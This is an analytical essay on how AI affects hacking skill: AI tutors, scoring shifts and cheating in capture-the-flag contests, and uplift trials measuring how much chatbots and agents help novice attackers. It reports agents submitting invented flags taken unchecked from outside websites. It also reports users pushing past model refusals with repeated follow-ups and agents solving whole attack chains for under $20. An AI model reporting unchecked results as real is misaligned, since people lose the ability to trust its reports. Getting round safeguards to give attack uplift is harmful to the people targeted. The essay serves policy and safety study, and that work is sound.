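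Nearly 7,000 American middle school pupils took part in a trial of an AI maths tutor that gave hints and explanations on a practice platform. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they answered fewer questions. It did not improve their overall results on a later test. When the platform required three correct answers in a row before a pupil could move on, the tutor helped with one of the items they had practised, but not more broadly.

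A more promising arrangement may be for the learner to perform the whole task while the AI watches and comments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication and an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, a very large effect. Empathic communication is very different from exploiting a memory bug, but a security tutor could work in much the same way, by reviewing a student's finished attack and explaining what they had missed.

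Competitive programming offers a closer comparison, because people practise alone on puzzles and are free to use AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and checked which users reached elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that users reach these contests when AI supplements their own practice, but not when it replaces it. The users chose how to use AI, so talent or ambition could explain part of the result.

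The Arizona State students probably asked both for explanations, such as why a jump instruction fails, and for finished work, such as the full script. But 23.4% of their queries were about debugging, and those are hard to classify. A student who reads the explanation and corrects the code has learned something, while one who just pastes in the fix may not have. The query looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the records which happened more often.

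A hacking course could test this by giving each student the tutor in some modules, chosen at random, and not in others, so that nobody goes without it for a whole semester. Each module would end with a supervised challenge in which students could not use AI. In the modules without the tutor, some students would use ordinary chatbots, as one Arizona State participant did after deciding that SENSAI's reasoning was not thorough enough. The trial would then partly measure whether the tutor teaches better than the chatbots students already have. For most teachers that is now the more practical question, since only 8 of the 293 students surveyed said that they never used AI outside the course.

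## What does a solved exercise show when AI can solve it?

Until someone runs such a trial, teachers and employers will mostly judge learners by the exercises they have solved. A captured flag used to be decent evidence that a person understood the weakness, because few people could capture it without that understanding. Now it may only mean that the person used a good AI model. The most evidence on how scores have changed comes from Carnegie Mellon's picoCTF competition.

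### Six years of picoCTF

In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) at CyLab, the institute that runs picoCTF, analysed the competition's records from 2021 to 2026. In that period, 14,286 people entered in 2,978 teams. The researchers paid particular attention to teams ranked 6th to 50th, who are serious competitors but not the best.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams finishing everything within 24 hours |
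|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 (different challenge set, not comparable) | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top fifty teams all solved every challenge and finished with the same score, so only speed separated them. Kearns and colleagues describe a shift that began in 2023 and accelerated. The points gap had narrowed considerably by 2025, but the other two columns show no steady trend before jumping in 2026.

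The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. A handful of teams with good agents could have produced that whole fall, since the figure depends only on the fastest team on each challenge, but ordinary participants also did better. On average, the share of the field that solved a hard challenge rose from between 5% and 7% to over 18%. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Among US middle and high school teams, the share that did so rose from roughly one in five to half in a year.

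AI is the obvious explanation, although the platform cannot record what people run on their own computers. Kearns and colleagues consider whether flags had leaked. Past leaks led to late bursts of solves among weaker teams, whereas the fast solves in 2026 came as soon as the contest opened, on new challenges. This difference seems a good reason to rule out leaks. They also say the challenges were no easier than before, which is harder to check because it rests on the organisers' own judgement. The contest had shrunk from 14 days to 10, but that should have made it harder to finish everything, and the change came in 2025, a year before the jump.

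There are also direct signs that some people used agents. Several accounts submitted wrong flags faster than a person could. Some participants wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had submitted fake flags they found on outside websites without checking them. We don't know how many others used agents more carefully.

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at the 2026 BSidesSF contest. A player who finished fifth there in 2025, competing alone, estimated that they would now finish about 75th without AI.

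### Did returning players lose skill?

The picoCTF result that looks most like evidence of lost skill comes from people who competed in more than one year. Of those who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their score percentile (the share of the field they beat), compared with 41% of those whose second competition came after 2023.

A player's percentile depends on how everyone else performs. Suppose a player solves 20 challenges one year and beats 70% of the field. The next year she solves 25 but beats only 60%, because many newcomers are using AI. She counts as having failed to improve, despite solving more challenges. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this effect but doubt that it accounts for a gap of 43 percentage points. They don't estimate how much of the gap it could explain.

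They offer two further explanations. The later group was probably broader and less specialised, and some returning players may have relied on AI so heavily that they did not develop the underlying skill. It is plausible that relying on AI limited what players learned, but this doesn't explain the percentile figure well, because the percentile is based on scores and a player who lets AI solve the challenges gets a higher score. Weaker skills would lower the percentile only if people practised with AI and then competed with less of it.

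The 84% is also a shaky baseline because it comes from one pair of years, 2021 and 2022, and the organisers expanded the beginner track in 2022. If that drew in more beginners, returning players would have moved up the ranking without getting better. The paper warns that the groups differ in size (800 people against 3,824), but both are large enough that chance would shift the gap by only about 3 points either way. Who was in each group and whom they were competing against matter more.

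Separate figures for each year would help show whether a stronger field explains the fall. First-time participants in 2024 did about as well as those in 2021, so returning players were probably not yet losing ground to much stronger newcomers. A stronger field would therefore be a poor explanation if most of the fall had happened by 2024, but a good one if it came in 2026. Kearns and colleagues also found that returning players improved less on hard challenges, which would be stronger evidence, but they give no figures for this.

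They use the same data to argue that 2026 did not simply attract more talented people, since a more talented intake would have raised performance across the board. But stronger newcomers would push returning players down the ranking whether their strength came from talent or from AI, so the fall among returning players is consistent with both explanations. The records are strong evidence that AI changed the scores, but they don't establish that anyone became less skilled.

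### What people ask the AI to do

A score doesn't show how a team used AI, so the organisers of an AI contest at Cyber Security Awareness Week, a student-run event, made teams hand in their conversations with the model or a full record of what their agent did. Xi and colleagues studied these records and gave no credit for a flag when the record did not explain how the team had found it. One rejected program did several correct calculations and then printed a flag that someone had typed into it beforehand.

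In the main 2025 contest, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. They could direct a chatbot themselves, leave the work to an autonomous agent, or combine the two.

| How the team worked | Teams | Average challenges solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a chatbot | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Combination | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The teams chose their own method, and those able to build an agent probably knew more about security and programming to begin with, so Xi and colleagues are right that the differences should not be read as the effect of autonomy. The figures also leave out 16 of the 38 teams because they had no valid solution to a challenge. Only five teams used agents, so one unusual team could change the results.

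The conversations are more informative about learning. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 48 of them. Two people checked 15 of the classifications and agreed with 12. In 29 conversations, the model led the work while the participant mainly asked for the next step or a complete solution. These averaged fewer than two rounds. Only seven were balanced collaborations, in which participants broke the problem down and checked the model's reasoning. These averaged about ten rounds.

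At Arizona State, by contrast, only 3.5% of queries to the course tutor asked for the full solution. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because this one counts single queries and the other counts whole conversations. Still, people may well ask for answers more often in a contest, where they are competing for rank and nobody has told the model to withhold solutions.

A short conversation doesn't prove that a student learned nothing, because the student may have studied the answer afterwards. Xi and colleagues did not test participants before or after the contest, so their study did not measure how much people learned. They plan to add these tests in future.

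It also raises the question of what organisers want people to learn. In a separate track for beginners, 18 teams had five weeks to build agents to solve five challenges involving memory bugs. All but one team built a single simple agent rather than several working together. The students got useful practice in making an agent reliable, but they could have finished without being able to exploit a memory bug themselves.

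### Is directing AI a skill?

Many strong players think the open online contest no longer tests hacking ability. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by an Australian player whose teams had ranked among the world's best, argues this. The player recalls that GPT-4 could already solve many medium challenges, but hard ones still decided contests. Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months before picoCTF 2026, could solve nearly all medium challenges and some hard ones. Teams could start an agent on every challenge and, after an hour, work on whatever was left. The player argues that with GPT-5.5, success came to depend on who could afford to run the most agents for the longest time.

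On this view beginners lose too, because the scoreboard used to let them see their progress as they solved more challenges, rose in the ranking and joined better teams. Now they have a reason to use AI before they have developed the instincts it replaces. The player suggests they use practice platforms instead, where nobody gains much by cheating.

Chess players use engines to prepare and to analyse their games, but are not allowed to consult them during a match. This weakens the comparison with chess engines that people often make when they argue that contests should simply adapt to AI. AI cannot yet sweep the hardest CTF finals, but this does little to protect contests, because teams usually have to get through easier qualifying rounds to reach those finals.

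Some organisers reply that directing AI well is itself a skill. Apvrille (2026), in *CTFs and AI*, draws on feedback from Ph0wn, a contest she helps to organise. On every challenge, some teams said AI had helped and others said it had not. On one challenge, a team reported a fully automatic solution, while three others said AI was no help at all. She argues that a good result often requires a well-designed setup and human guidance.

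These differences might reflect skill, but also which model a team could afford. Fewer than 30% of respondents had a paid AI account, and Apvrille agrees that a large subscription helps. Her survey suggests that the angriest players are not typical. About 80% had no objection to AI, including 30% who said they would rather take their time over a few challenges and learn, with or without AI. She doesn't say how many people replied.

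Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports on a contest run by Hack The Box, in which 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. The company's chief executive said that AI appears most often alongside some of the strongest practitioners, not in place of them, and that human skill is becoming more important. But we would see the same pattern if the agents had put those teams in the top 25. Hack The Box also sells training to people, so it benefits if people believe that human skill still matters.

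*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang et al., 2026) reports on a live contest in which agents that wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools beat most human teams and came second overall. This result is harder to reconcile with the organisers' reply, because if agents can direct themselves that well, a high score may require little skill at directing them. In the Cyber Security Awareness Week contest, the three teams that combined human direction with agents solved some reverse-engineering challenges that the two fully autonomous teams could not, but five teams are too few to settle the question.

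Directing AI can be a real skill even if a contest score doesn't measure it well. *The CTF scene is dead* points out that much of the software needed to coordinate agents is freely available. An employer hiring someone to supervise agents would need to know whether that person can spot a false result, and the picoCTF participants whose agents submitted fake flags evidently didn't spot them.

### Bans, divisions and new kinds of contest

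Some organisers have banned AI outright. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids everything from autonomous agents to code completion. The organisers considered allowing only free models, but thought a simple rule would be easier to understand and would not go out of date as free models improved. They say they will not enforce the policy, and compare it to the ban on sharing flags, which has also depended on trust.

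It is easier to trust that players aren't using AI when they are all in the same room. The LakeCTF final brought ten teams to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL (2026) reports that players enjoyed going without AI and that the organisers were surprised by how well they took it, though a university is likely to report favourably on its own event. The finalists' scores ranged from 657 to 1,843 points, so the contest could still separate strong teams, in contrast to the fifty-way tie at picoCTF.

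Bans have worked less well in online contests. The Rochester Institute of Technology's student contest banned the use of AI to solve challenges and tried hard to enforce the rule. *ritsec 2026* (2026), a retrospective by the person in charge of the contest's challenges, reports that the organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. They mostly examined teams near the top, so they think they missed many others. They disqualified 28 of the 36 teams that entered from the top 50 in the world ranking. The most common giveaway was an invented flag that looked plausible but that nobody would have found by solving the challenge. About 20 teams appealed, and one succeeded.

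Brigham Young University's contest was also meant to be free of AI. In *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), an organiser describes working down the ranking until ten honest teams remained. Some of the 65 had cheated in older ways, such as opening a second account to get extra guesses, so the number does not measure AI use. On most of the banned teams, only one member had broken the rules.

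Other contests have tried to make cheating less worthwhile. UMassCTF (2026), for example, offered the same challenges in two divisions. The regular division allowed agents and awarded the prizes. The "Old Fashioned" division encouraged players to ask chatbots questions and get help with scripts, but asked them not to hand a whole challenge to an agent. It relied on honesty and had no prizes, which would have given players a reason to cheat.

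US Cyber Games' *Season VI, US Cyber Open CTFs* allows only four AI models, all fairly small and open-weight. The organisers accept that using AI well is relevant to security work. But the contest is the first step in selecting a national team, and the international finals restrict or forbid AI, so the organisers need to know who can manage without it. Coaches can ask any competitor who scores points to explain a solution, and top performers must document theirs before receiving prizes.

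Some organisers would rather change the challenges. The student contest iCTF added a category about AI agents in 2026, according to ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). The security firm OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for new formats. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, argues that the problem is awarding fixed points for a flag, because once AI can get the flag, the score measures only luck and spending. He built a challenge in which teams took apart a shooting game and wrote programs to play it against each other. Teams could always improve, and they took noticeably different approaches. Debono says he doesn't know how to do the same for cryptography or web challenges. This kind of format would also measure hacking and AI use together, so it might keep the competition worthwhile without showing a teacher what a student can do alone.

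### Asking students to explain

Teachers can judge a solved exercise more easily than contest organisers can, because they know their students and can question them. The French military's cyber command (COMCYBER) and the schools directorate (DGESCO) use this advantage in their 2026 rules for a national contest for school pupils. Their *Règlement de l'évènement Capture The Flag « Passe ton Hack d'abord ! »* allows AI only under a teacher's control. Pupils must understand and adapt any solution they use, and may not post a challenge online to get the answer.

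In the United States, the National Cyber League, which more than 500 colleges enter, has let participants use AI freely since autumn 2024. *A Case Study for Combating Student Overuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Sugerman, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), written by nineteen students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and their professor, describes the effect. The students admit they were tempted to let AI do their thinking, and that it often worked. They thought someone could reach the top 500 of more than 8,000 entrants without understanding the solutions.

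The students then built their own contest, in which players walk around the campus to find challenges. They could use AI as much as they liked, but each week they had to explain their work to the group, and the professor pressed anyone who struggled. One student had to look up what a Caesar cipher was before making a game about it. The students believe that having to teach each other stopped them from relying too heavily on AI. Nobody tested this, and people who volunteer to build a contest are probably keen to learn anyway, but a teacher could easily try the method.

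Syracuse University's *When AI Enters the Arena* describes a contest in which 20 students could use AI on ten challenges while researchers looked at whether the AI helped them think or only made them faster. The university has not yet reported an answer.

Kearns and colleagues also plan challenges in which students must explain their method and its limits as well as submit a flag. They plan to hold contests within a single classroom, where people can see how their neighbours are working. A new course will teach students to set limits on an AI agent and check its results. The worldwide scoreboard will stay, mainly to attract and motivate beginners.

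They are also developing badges for progress through a sequence of lessons and challenges. They argue that these would mean more than a contest rank, partly because they designed many of the challenges before AI could solve them. That doesn't help much with a student who attempts the challenges today, since a model can solve old exercises as well as new ones. A badge would be more convincing if students had to earn at least part of it under supervision.

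A written explanation has the same weakness, because AI can write that too. The RITSEC organisers could often tell when it had, since honest teams talked eagerly about what they had tried, while others sent polished documents with little thought behind them. They doubt that this will work for long. A conversation is harder to fake, because a teacher can change a detail of the exercise and ask what would happen, or watch the student start on a similar program. This takes far longer than checking a flag, which is a serious drawback in a subject that adopted automatically marked exercises partly because it had so few expert teachers.

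## Who gains more from AI help in attacks, novices or experienced people?

Attackers can keep using AI while they work, so the question is how much it helps them and whether it helps some more than others. *Hacking with AI*, a report from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, explains why the answer affects policy. If AI mostly helps novices, more people will be able to carry out simple attacks, which many organisations already fail to stop. If it mostly helps experienced hackers, governments have more reason to worry about espionage by hostile states.

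In other kinds of work, weaker performers often gain more from AI, a pattern researchers call skill levelling. Shen and Tamkin (2026) write in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that AI significantly raises productivity across professions, particularly among novices.

For hacking, the best evidence is a randomised trial in which novices seemed to gain more, though chance could explain the difference. In a much larger contest, weaker teams also had the larger advantage with AI in the number of challenges solved, so the two results conflict less than press coverage of the contest suggested. That coverage gave the impression that AI helps elite teams and holds beginners back.

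### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the trial from RAND to learn how AI affects attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a whole attack. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

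Participants with AI used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sperisen and colleagues describe these as chatbots rather than agents. All participants had eight hours.

The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical" participants, who were fairly capable computer users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Neither group represented professional attackers, so the trial can't show how much AI helps an expert.

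| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues report that neither the uplift in completing whole chains nor the speed figures were generally statistically significant. They say only that the larger estimates for novices may indicate skill levelling.

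### Why an 18-point gap can be chance

If 157 people divide evenly by access to AI and again into two skill tiers, each group has about 39 people. In groups that small, an uplift of 18 points could be due to chance.

Suppose, then, that 40 novices work without AI and 30% of them finish the chain, while another 40 work with AI and 48% finish. These success rates are invented, but they give the right gap. The standard error is the typical amount by which the measured gap would vary if someone repeated the trial with new people:

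standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or about 11 points

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −3 to 39 points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes 30 points, so we can't conclude that AI did nothing for these novices.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because both uplifts are uncertain. If the technical participants, also in groups of 40, went from 60% to 65%, the difference between the two uplifts would be 13 points, with a standard error of about 15. The interval for that difference would run from about −17 to 43, so technical participants could easily have gained more.

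With these success rates, a trial would need roughly 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point uplift. To detect the 13-point difference in uplift between novices and technical participants, it would need about 430 people in each of four groups, which is more than ten times RAND's total. Few research budgets could cover a trial that large, so small trials will probably keep producing results on this question that are suggestive but not conclusive.

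### Help with getting started

Aguirre and colleagues found that AI gave novices the most uplift on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help at every step.

Suppose 200 novices attempt a three-step chain, and without AI half of those who reach each step complete it. One kind of AI raises the success rate on the first step to 80% but doesn't help after that. Another raises the rate to 60% on every step.

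| | Complete step 1 | Complete step 2 | Complete step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| AI that helps only with the first step | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| AI that helps a little with every step | 120 | 72 | 43 |

About the same number of people finish with either kind of AI. With onboarding help, the gain shrinks from 60 people early in the chain to 15 by the end, while with help at every step it stays at around 20. The gain also shrank along the chain for RAND's novices.

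Onboarding is a plausible explanation, and it fits the Austrian beginner's account of getting started with an agent, which Schachner and Wachter describe as "structured orientation". But the first questions may also have been easier for a chatbot to answer correctly. Fewer people reach the later questions, so any uplift there is harder to measure. And if AI gets weaker people past the first step, the group attempting the second step is weaker on average, which could hide some of the help AI gives there.

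If Aguirre and colleagues are right, the novices who matter most are those who would otherwise give up in the first hour. They recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that businesses prepare for attackers who persist longer. They also want future studies to focus on bottlenecks, the steps where a little help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

### Speed and refusals

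The speed figures are hard to interpret because they cover only people who completed a challenge. Suppose ten novices finish without AI in an average of four hours. With AI, the same ten average three hours, and five slower people who would otherwise have failed finish in an average of seven. The overall average with AI is then about four hours and 20 minutes, so AI appears to have slowed people down even though it helped all fifteen.

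This effect would tend to make the 2.2-fold speed-up for novices an underestimate. But the figure is unreliable, because it is not statistically significant and may be based on only a few people who finished.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI, or around 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from chatbots with their safeguards on, under access rules that differ between companies and users.

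We can't tell how much the refusals reduced the uplift. Comparing people who were refused with people who were not would not measure this, because those who got further into an attack probably asked more of the questions that models refuse. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

### Earlier trials

Earlier attempts to measure uplift in hacking used weaker models and weaker designs. A DFRLab study in June 2023 had only four participants, which made it closer to a set of interviews than a trial. They played online hacking games using either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three had never written code. ChatGPT helped them produce working code and commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice its mistakes.

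*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 volunteers at Meta. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half, the "novices", had technical backgrounds but weren't security experts. Everyone spent an hour on a practice machine without AI, then an hour on a different one with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time.

With AI, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack. Because participants always used AI in the second hour, some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice in the first. The experts had more mixed opinions of the model than the novices did, and one complained that it slowed them down by offering too much help.

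### What a benchmark can measure

Testing a model costs much less than testing people. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of eight tasks for comparing models. Each is a task that a "script kiddie", hackers' slang for an unskilled attacker who depends on other people's programs, might realistically attempt. The researchers ran ten models on the tasks and recorded whether each model refused and whether the code it wrote was complete enough to use. Most of the models produced complete code.

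A benchmark shows what a model will supply when a researcher asks the questions. It doesn't test whether a novice can think of the questions, run the code, notice when it fails and work out why. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show what the novice would have managed with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety researchers rely too heavily on static benchmarks and should measure uplift in people.

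Benchmarks are still useful because researchers can find out in a day, without recruiting anyone, whether a model can write the code at all. If it can't, it probably won't help a novice much.

Che and colleagues also ran a human study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). This is one of the few statistically significant results in the field, but getting one step further does not necessarily mean completing an attack.

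Che and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each task and then combined the estimates, but the result was less clear. A randomly chosen person with AI code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without, where 50% would mean no effect. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result is not statistically significant. There were only about 13 attempts per task, and Che and colleagues reasonably suggest that eight tasks were too few for this kind of analysis.

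Their study also suggests that AI code narrows skill gaps. Among people who worked both with and without it, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap with the top performers.

Some of that is probably luck. People who do badly once tend to do better the next time even if nothing has changed, because some of them were having a bad day. Top performers also have little room to improve. To separate these effects from the effect of AI, researchers could have another group attempt two sets of tasks without AI and see how much of the gap the weaker performers close anyway.

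### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, the contest that seemed to show the opposite, for 72 hours in November 2025. It had 36 challenges in nine areas of security. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, a briefing for security executives, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one challenge. The AI-assisted teams connected AI agents to the platform and supervised them.

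| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI-assisted relative to human-only | Speed, AI-assisted relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI-assisted teams had their biggest advantage in solving challenges when weaker teams were included, and their biggest advantage in speed among the top teams. The headline of SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes only the speed advantage, but the article also mentions that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges.

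The speed figures for weaker teams are also confusing. The briefing puts AI-assisted teams 43% ahead across all teams that solved a challenge, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. The briefing uses medians, so the contradiction may come from a few very slow teams that dragged down the mean without affecting the median.

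Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, a blog post about the briefing, adds that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower, often because their agents got stuck in loops. That is plausible, since a beginner may not recognise that an agent is making no progress. But weak teams with AI also solved challenges that similar teams without it never finished. Those solves were probably slow and would raise the average time, as the five extra novices do in the invented example above.

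The blog post also presents the speed figure as "up to 4.1x more output" for elite teams, which is wrong, or at least very misleading. The top AI-assisted teams solved individual challenges about four times as fast, but their solve rate was only 1.69 times as high. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

### What the contest can't tell us

Teams in NeuroGrid chose whether to enter with an agent, so the AI-assisted teams may have been more skilled or keener to begin with, as in the Cyber Security Awareness Week contest. Some human-only teams may also have consulted chatbots, which would make the measured advantage too small.

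Hack The Box defined its elite tier by contest ranking rather than prior skill. A middling team whose agent lifted it into the top 5% would therefore count as an elite AI-assisted team, and its speed would count as evidence of what AI does for elite hackers. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite tier contained six AI-assisted teams and 48 human-only teams. A figure based on six teams could change a lot if one of them had not competed.

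The solve rates also need care. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios so that popular challenges would not dominate, but this gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams solve it 20% of the time, while their rates on another challenge are 3% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4, although the AI-assisted teams solved only about twice as much overall.

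The briefing says that AI's advantage peaked on medium-difficulty challenges, at a ratio of 3.89, and advises companies to give AI to mid-career staff first. But the contest data cover the difficulty of challenges, not participants' career stages. In percentage points, AI-assisted teams had a larger lead on very easy challenges (23.5 points, 42.6% against 19.1%) than on easy ones (14.2 points, 20.1% against 5.9%), even though the ratio was higher on the easy ones.

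The briefing also recommends that employers invest in both security and AI training. This may well be good advice, but the company sells training, so it would benefit if employers followed it.

Hack The Box's conclusion from NeuroGrid, that AI makes top teams faster but not more capable, may no longer hold. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams solved every challenge in the company's annual business contest in 2024, three did in 2025, and 15 did in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed over that period, so AI may not be the whole explanation.

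### How both results can be true

RAND's trial and NeuroGrid both suggest that weaker participants get a larger advantage from AI in completing tasks. On speed, however, RAND's novices seemed to gain more than its technical participants, while NeuroGrid's top teams had a far larger advantage than everyone else.

Who gains more probably depends partly on the tool. A chatbot gives advice that a novice needs and an experienced person may already know. An agent can save its user much more time, provided they can tell when it has gone wrong, which experienced people are better at.

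The two studies also covered different ranges of skill. Almost all of RAND's technical participants failed the harder chains, while NeuroGrid's best human team solved everything. Many of the people RAND classed as technical might have ranked well below the top 5% in NeuroGrid. Both studies are consistent with AI help being more valuable to complete beginners who don't know where to start, and to experts who can direct several agents at once, than to people in between.

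Who gains more also depends on the type of task. Help with getting started matters a great deal in an attack chain, because someone who can't get past the first step fails. It matters less in a contest, where a team stuck on one challenge can move on to another.

Even if an AI model multiplied everyone's odds of success by 2.15, who gained more would depend on how hard the task was for each group without help.

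| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 48% | 18 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.1 |

If novices start at 30% and technical participants at 90%, novices gain 18 points and technical participants gain 5, the same as RAND's estimates. On a harder task, where novices start at 2% and technical participants at 30%, the technical participants gain far more. These starting rates are invented, so they don't show what happened in RAND's trial, but a gain of 18 points against 5 needn't mean that AI inherently helps novices more.

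The same arithmetic applies to NeuroGrid. If top human-only teams solve 60% of the challenges, AI-assisted teams can solve at most 1.67 times as many, however good their agents are. The solve-rate advantage therefore had to narrow somewhat among top teams.

Who gains more therefore depends on the attack. With the chatbots of 2025, novices plausibly gained most on simple attacks that some of them could already manage. Almost everyone failed RAND's harder chains, so there was little to compare, although AI agents solved the same challenges a few months later.

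## What can a novice do now that AI agents solve the exercises themselves?

RAND's researchers gave their challenges to an AI agent, which solved each one, including the harder ones, in under an hour. Sperisen and colleagues reported in June 2026 that solving the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. With an agent, a novice may only have to ask for the work to be done, rather than understand a chatbot's advice well enough to act on it.

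### RAND's retest

The agent was Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets the company's Claude models write and run code on the user's computer. The researchers used two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges without expertise. They inferred this from a retest in which they supervised the agent themselves instead of recruiting new novices. They could presumably tell a stuck process from a slow one, which a beginner might not be able to do. The agent needed so little help that the conclusion is probably right for many people, but the retest didn't measure what share of novices would succeed.

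In one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the time and cost figures may be slightly too favourable. The researchers point out that real attackers could benefit in the same way if a company only partly repairs a system after a break-in.

### From learning to delegating

The uplift from a chatbot depends on what the user can do with its advice, while the uplift from an agent depends mostly on whether the user can get it running and how often it then succeeds. If no novice can complete a hard attack chain alone, 60% can set up an agent, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, then 54% of novices complete the chain, an uplift of 54 percentage points. This calculation doesn't include their knowledge of hacking, which may not improve from using the agent.

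Setting up the agent is an obstacle for some people, but Sperisen and colleagues think it is shrinking quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation. They also point out that script kiddies no longer need other people's programs, because an agent can write and run the code on demand.

Delegation also changes skill levelling. If a novice and an experienced person give the same task to the same agent, they should succeed about equally often, so whoever would have done worse alone gains more. Experience would still help with whatever the agent leaves to its user, such as choosing a target or noticing that a result is false. A practice exercise hardly tests these skills, because it supplies the target and checks the flag. A better test would give some novices an agent and others a chatbot, on a task where nobody tells them whether they succeeded.

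### How the AI Security Institute grades its tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's trial, has tested models on its own hacking tasks since 2023. It grades each task by the experience a person would typically need to solve it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines these grades for a set of 70 tasks.

| Grade | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
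|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI's example of a technical non-expert is a data analyst, so many novices would fail even the easiest tasks. Each grade applies to a single task, so a model that solves an expert task can't necessarily do everything an expert does at work. The set has only eight expert tasks, so one or two can change the score considerably.

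In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks. By October 2025 they completed about half, and a model had completed an expert task for the first time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 and available only to selected users, succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

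AISI also estimates the longest tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI thought the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

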